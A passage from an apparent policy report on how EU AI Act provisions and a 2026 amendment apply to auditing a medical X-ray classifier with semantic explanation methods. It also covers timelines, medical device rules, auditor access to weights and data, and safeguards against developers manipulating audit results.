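The amended rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and take measures against the biases they find. Semantic explanation can help because it can find drains that nobody labelled, but it does not meet the requirement alone. The article also covers where the data came from, why personal data were originally collected and what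 the data are supposed to represent, and filters can't reveal this information.

Checking for discrimination may require data on ethnic origin or health, whose use EU law restricts. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, and the 2026 amendment extends this to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same safeguards. Sorting photographs with a "dark skin" filter probably does not avoid these restrictions, since it produces much the same information about people.

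Article 11, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for authorities to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, the provider's name and the version, including how it relates to earlier versions. The list also includes datasheets on the training data, where relevant. An audit record would fit well into this documentation, and its first field and its entries on repair and retest correspond to the item on versions. But a provider could presumably document a system adequately without naming any of its units.

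The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* reasonably matches explainability techniques to several of these points. For the hospital, though, the most important fact is that the classifier finds 93% of treated cases and 64% of untreated ones. The company could report this without explaining any filter, though it might never have compared the two groups if the filters had not pointed to drains.

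Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* page goes further and says that complying with rules such as the AI Act requires understanding each component, which seems too strong. None of these articles mentions neurons or filters, and the wording of Article 13 allows systems that offer no explanation of this kind.

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers have to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for their work. Access can be through a remote connection if appropriate. An authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

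Article 74 is about access, so semantic explanation does not satisfy it, but explanation would make the access more useful. An authority could run ConceptScope on the training data and find the drains. It would need the weights or the activations to examine the filters, and the article mentions neither. The authority also keeps its powers under general product law to take samples and reverse-engineer them, so it might gain access to the model that way. Companies will probably contest how far these powers extend.

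The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives individuals the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, but it may know little about the model's internals and would depend on what the provider had passed on.

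BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation has to enable people to challenge the decision. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), likewise says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A list of a model's named filters would do little to meet this need, because it describes the model in general. A relevance score or a counterfactual for the person's own picture could help, but the person would also need to know what the staff did with the output.

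The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The patient whose lung condition was missed could not rely on it if the classifier counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, though other laws may give a similar right.

### When the rules apply

The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, the amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 10, 11 and 13.

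| Provision | Annex III systems | Regulated products, including medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 10, 11 and 13 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 74 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | No right under this article |

Articles 74 and 86 are in Chapter IX and apply from the Act's general application date, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) describes as unchanged. Their practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful. Both depend on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in one of the postponed sections. An authority also cannot easily show that it needs source code to check requirements that do not yet apply.

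According to its preamble, the amendment was needed because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Until there are standards, providers have little guidance on how thorough an examination for bias has to be.

### Medical imaging devices

A company that sells an X-ray classifier in the EU is already subject to the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. When the AI Act's requirements also apply, from 2028, the authority that supervises medical devices will normally enforce them. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection, so the exact duties for imaging devices may still change.

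In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued joint principles on transparency, under which companies should communicate a model's logic when that information is available. The FDA then published draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that companies describe the model, its data and its performance for different groups of patients, and it includes an example model card. Neither document recommends naming a network's units. Under both, a record like the one for the X-ray classifier would be supporting evidence, and clinical performance would still matter most.

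### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs finds only the failures those inputs trigger. Explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable and give developers little help in fixing faults. An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures more efficiently and examine the model's internals. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results help the auditor decide where to look for failures.

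The argument is strongest for shortcuts that nobody suspects. A radiologist might well think of chest drains without seeing any filters, but probably not of a faint trace left by one hospital's scanner. For an image classifier with a narrow purpose, access to the training data may be more useful than access to the weights, since people would have noticed the problem from the 72% and 3% before examining the network.

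Developers have several reasons to refuse auditors access to their models and training data. Someone who obtains the weights can copy a product that took years to build, or look for ways to attack it. Medical images are confidential, and the hospitals that supplied them may have forbidden the company to share them. Audits also take up engineers' time. Some companies presumably fear that the findings will be used in court, which is understandable but not a good reason for the public to accept less scrutiny.

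Most of the legitimate concerns about giving auditors access involve copying and disclosure, and controlled conditions can reduce them. Casper and colleagues discuss work on secure premises, legal duties of confidentiality and remote interfaces that do not release the weights. The AI Act similarly allows remote access to datasets and binds authorities to confidentiality. Such arrangements seem workable for a classifier the size of a ResNet-50, which runs on an ordinary computer in a locked room. The record should include what access the auditor had, because "no shortcut found" is much weaker evidence after a week of submitting pictures than after a month with the weights and the data.

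### Guarding against interference

The party under audit can manipulate the explanations. Good safeguards make the result depend as little as possible on material the developer prepared.

The auditor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the hospital's copy has the same fingerprint, the hospital is using the audited model. If the auditor cannot inspect that copy, they can send the same pictures to both copies and compare the scores, though agreement on a few thousand pictures is weaker evidence.

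The auditor should also choose the probe images and the list of concepts, run their own software, and keep some images secret until the developer can no longer change the model. Using two unrelated methods to name units is better than using one. If the named units suggest that drains no longer affect the classifier, but editing a drain out of an image still changes the classifier's answer, the auditor should rely on the editing result. Monitoring the classifier on real patients provides a further check after the audit.

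The findings don't help much to hold a developer to account if the developer chooses the auditor, pays them and can veto publication. The audit record should name who paid and who could change the text. A second team could also rerun a few randomly chosen entries, which would cost far less than repeating the audit.

### Use in practice so far

No public enforcement decision appears to have relied on named units or concept scores, and none could have been made yet under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Fraunhofer HHI promotes SemanticLens for audits and regulatory compliance, but its page does not describe an audit by a regulator or for a customer.

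The closest examples are academic. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatology audit covered apps available to the public, though it did not name hidden units. Researchers who publish such findings cannot compel a company to open its data or withdraw a product.

A regulator's first case would probably rely on differences in accuracy and on edited pictures, because a court can understand both without accepting any theory about filters. For the X-ray classifier, the gap between 93% and 64% would be enough reason to act. The named units would be more useful later, when the company has to find the cause and show that its repair addressed it.
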